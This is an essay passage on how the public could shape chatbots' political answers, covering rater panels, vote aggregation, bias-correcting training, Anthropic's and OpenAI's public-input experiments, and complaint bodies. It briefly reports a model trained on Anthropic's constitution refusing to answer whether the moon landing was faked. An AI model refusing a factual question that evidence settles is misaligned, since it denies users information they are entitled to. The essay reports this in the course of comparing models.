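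Using representative raters might also change a chatbot's politics less than supporters hope. In the same study, the raters' politics had only a small effect on the trained models. Training can also make the chatbot less representative than the panel. If the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak, a view held by a modest majority of the panel can appear in nearly all of the chatbot's answers.

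### One panel, three possible winners

The provider also has to decide how to combine the panel's views. Suppose the panel's members rank three options for what the chatbot should do when someone asks whether the minimum wage should rise.

| Share of panel | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Argue one side | Give both sides | Decline |
| 35% | Decline | Give both sides | Argue one side |
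| 25% | Give both sides | Decline | Argue one side |

If the provider counts only first choices, arguing one side wins with 40%, although the other 60% like it least. In a runoff, declining wins by 60% to 40%, because giving both sides has the fewest first choices and drops out, and its supporters switch to declining. But if the provider compares the options two at a time, giving both sides beats arguing one side by 60% to 40% and declining by 65% to 35%. It also has the best average position, at 1.75, compared with 2.05 for declining and 2.20 for arguing one side.

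Nobody on the panel changed their mind between these counts, so the engineer who picked the counting method chose the chatbot's behaviour, perhaps without noticing that the choice was political. The person who wrote the list of options had similar power, because declining would have won if "give both sides" had been left off.

There is a good case for presenting both sides here, since nobody ranks that option last. But no method of combining rankings is best for every panel. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no such method can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. A provider can still publish its method before it sees the votes, which would stop it from picking the method that produces the answer it prefers.

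### Keeping disagreement and correcting for bias

Some researchers have tried to avoid reducing a panel to a single average. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), for example, proposes simulated juries. Someone first divides the jury seats among groups. The software then fills the seats with simulated labellers from those groups, repeats the draw many times, and reports a typical verdict and how the jurors differed.

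For example, if 75% of trade unionists and 25% of restaurant owners would accept a particular answer about wages, a jury of eight unionists and four owners would on average accept it by seven votes to five. A jury of four unionists and eight owners would on average reject it by the same margin. The method makes the disagreement visible, and it also makes someone responsible for allocating the seats. If the provider published the allocation, critics could argue about it instead of guessing whose views had been lost in an average.

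Other methods treat part of the raters' preferences as an error to remove. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Someone first declares an attribute that should not influence the result. The method then estimates how much the raters favour answers with that attribute, either individually or as a group. If answer L has it and answer R does not, the probability that rater $k$ chooses L is

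$$P_k(L \succ R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_L - r_R + \theta_k)}}$$

Here $r_L - r_R$ is the difference in quality, and $\theta_k$ is the rater's bias. The chatbot learns from the quality difference but not from the estimated bias.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this on answers signed with invented names, using 60 simulated raters programmed to favour certain names. One model signed with women's and men's names about equally often before training, but after ordinary DPO it used a woman's name about 96% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of such shifts, depending on the model and the type of name. In another test, based on 227 real raters who had favoured longer answers, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO added. Judged quality did not fall in the test with names. The quality scores in the length test are harder to interpret because the judge also favoured longer answers.

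They have not tested the method on political answers, where it would face a more basic problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that supports a higher minimum wage to one that opposes it, a gap of 0.405 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The supportive answer could be better by 0.405, or the two could be equally good and the raters biased toward it by 0.405. Ferrara and colleagues prove that one cannot tell these cases apart from the votes when the raters share the bias.

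Someone therefore has to choose how often the trained model should show the attribute. By default, the model keeps the rate it started with, including any political lean from its corpus. Engineers can instead set a target, such as supporting a higher wage in half of its answers. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of this rate, or "anchor", "a normative decision", and they want the people affected to take part in it. But if someone declared "attributes warming to human activity" as the bias to remove, the method would stop the model from learning to prefer accurate answers about climate change.

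If a provider estimated each rater's political bias separately, it would in effect create a record of that person's politics. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as personal data. The provider could instead estimate bias for the raters as a group, without recording who gave which answer. In these tests, a group estimate worked about as well as individual ones.

### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

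Panels of raters judge answers one at a time, so the public could have more influence by writing the rules that govern thousands of answers. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes their method in detail.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, and participants had to cast about 30 votes before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals they considered irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

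The researchers did not simply keep the statements with the most votes. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree in group A}) \times P(\text{agree in group B})$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with it, it would score 0.72 and just miss.

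*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. But it protects only the groups that the software finds, so a minority scattered across both groups would be unprotected. Whether a statement passes also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90% of every group supports would pass with two or three groups, but with four it would score 0.66 and fail.

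The researchers set the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic was then using for its commercial Claude models. The two overlapped by roughly half. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. One of its principles was that answers should be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic".

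Few people would object to that, which is partly why it passed, but it does not settle whether an answer about the minimum wage should begin with pay or with jobs. A rule that selects for broad agreement will tend to leave out questions people disagree on, which the model then has to answer by its own interpretation. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

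They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about equally well on language and math tests, and human raters noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. On survey questions about politics, the two models matched liberals and conservatives in similar proportions, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give political opinions.

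The same model was more willing than the one with Anthropic's constitution to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. This is one example, but it counts against the fear that public rules will let popular opinion override facts. People can want a chatbot to follow the evidence even when they hold some mistaken beliefs.

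Anthropic kept its own constitution, which it controls, and used the public's draft as one source of ideas. In March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the company calling the 79-page version from January 2026 "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions".

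### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI consulted people about examples instead of principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each one, and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

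The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears. Participants never read the document, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-5's interpretation of it. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules and may partly explain why its judgments matched the participants'. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different set could have produced a different figure.

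Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. A user can therefore ask for a speech either for or against a higher minimum wage.

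Many participants also wanted the model to write political content for specific audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale. That was probably sensible, since someone judging a single message to waitresses in Ohio has little reason to think about what a campaign could do with a million such messages. But the refusal shows that OpenAI had the final say. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and admitted that such an automated process "may not offer enough legitimacy".

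The company published a follow-up in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released criteria for judging answers that participants in the original survey had written or rated. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. One prompt was about whether universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and on average rated a one-sided answer as something to avoid.

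Hitzig and colleagues released a full version of their criteria, which includes some that contradict each other, and a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. On basic income, it requires an answer to discuss whether payments discourage work, but has no separate criterion about reducing poverty. A supporter of basic income could reasonably see that as slanted, even though another criterion calls for thorough pros and cons.

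In another test with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, scores based on the criteria predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues combined everyone's rankings by average position, the scores predicted which of two answers ranked higher about 75% of the time. Criteria from a crowd therefore predict the crowd's combined ranking better than an individual's choice. The GPT-5 models the researchers tested typically met at least two of the four criteria in the shorter version. OpenAI presented the dataset as a research tool and did not commit to training its models on it.

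### Which questions and which public

Companies chose the starting statements or prompts in all these trials, which limited what participants could object to. Huang and colleagues let people add statements, however, and doubt that their 21 starting statements made much difference among the final 275. A speech published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government group for digital innovation, describes an alternative in which 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online forum held with OpenAI. Participants could then ask for rules on wages or elections that the company would have preferred to avoid.

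People also need time to consider the consequences of a rule. In November 2025, the *People Shaping AI* project at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash for a public deliberation. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people from India and the United States discussed how people should use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The forum did not cover politics, and the companies asked for feedback without handing over the decision. A similar forum could discuss political answers, and participants could hear from economists before deciding how a chatbot should present evidence about wages.

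None of these groups could speak for everyone who uses the models. All the participants in Anthropic's project were American. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. But giving each country seats by population would let Indian and Chinese participants outvote Swedes on how a chatbot should discuss Swedish wages.

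A better arrangement might separate general rules from national ones. An international panel could decide whether a chatbot should disclose its instructions or give more space to stronger evidence. A Swedish panel could decide which positions an answer about Swedish politics should cover. The provider would still have to prevent either panel from overriding some things, such as accurate answers about who won an election, because a national majority may want its chatbot to repeat a comforting falsehood.

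### Choosing a political default

Letting users choose avoids the problem of combining votes. In the example with three options, everyone could get their first choice, with 40% of users having a chatbot that argues one side, 35% one that declines and 25% one that gives both sides.

Users can already ask ChatGPT for a particular perspective. OpenAI has also raised the possibility of offering several defaults that reflect different value systems, but it would still decide which ones to offer. A menu with "left", "centre" and "right" would suit American politics better than Swedish politics, and would leave out someone who wants a higher minimum wage and less immigration. People who never open the settings would also get whatever the company had picked.

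The most serious objection is that people may choose a chatbot that confirms what they already think. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports a survey in which 47% of participants said that talking to chatbots made them feel more certain about their beliefs. Some may have felt more certain because they saw good evidence, but a chatbot that argued only the user's side could have the same effect without it.

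Providers could reduce this risk by letting users choose the form of an answer but not its conclusion. For example, a user could ask for more economic data, shorter answers or the strongest case against her own view. If a provider did offer partisan settings, the chatbot could display the user's choice beside every political answer, so that months later she would not mistake its answers for neutral ones.

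### Complaints and appeals

Users who dislike an answer can usually press a feedback button, but the company decides whether to act on it. American federal agencies must let their staff report answers that violate the federal neutrality principles, but this requirement doesn't help private users. The Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms take some disputes to a certified outside body. Those provisions mainly concern decisions such as removing a post, and they don't cover search engines, the category in which the European Commission placed ChatGPT. No large provider appears to have created an independent body to hear appeals about its model's political answers.

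Chatbots could have a complaints body, as some other industries do. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation, for example, hears complaints against many newspapers and can require them to print corrections. Its code lets newspapers campaign for a party or a policy, but they must be accurate and distinguish comment from fact. A similar body could hold chatbots to those standards without having to decide what a neutral answer about the minimum wage looks like.

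Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, is a closer comparison because a technology company created it. The board can make Meta restore or remove individual posts, while its recommendations about the company's rules are advisory. In 2021, it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that the company had set no time limit and had no clear rule for an indefinite ban. The company, then called Facebook, responded with a two-year suspension and new rules for public figures. It wrote the new policy itself, but it had to justify itself in public and change a decision about a major politician.

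An appeal about a chatbot would have to work differently, because there is no single post to restore. A restaurant worker who thinks a chatbot stresses job losses too much cannot prove it with one answer. A trade union could support her complaint with several thousand answers collected before and after a suspected change. The appeal body would also need the power to see the provider's rating instructions in confidence. If it found an instruction to mark down every answer that did not open with job losses, it could compare the instruction with the provider's published promise of objectivity.

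The body could make binding decisions on whether the provider had broken its own rules. It could also issue public recommendations on whether those rules were good ones, and require a reasoned reply within, say, 60 days. This would address the worry about political overseers, since nobody outside the company could dictate an answer. However, a provider could escape an unwelcome ruling by weakening its promises. It would at least have to do so openly, and users could see from the new wording that the chatbot no longer aimed to be objective about wages.

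Political campaigns would probably flood any body that hears public complaints about a chatbot. The body should judge the evidence and ignore how many people complained, because one organised group could send thousands of identical complaints. It would also need members whom neither the provider nor the government could easily replace. Facebook chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, who then helped it select the other members, and it pays for the board through a trust. An AI provider could copy the trust but let a randomly selected public panel approve the members, including people from countries where the chatbot has many users.
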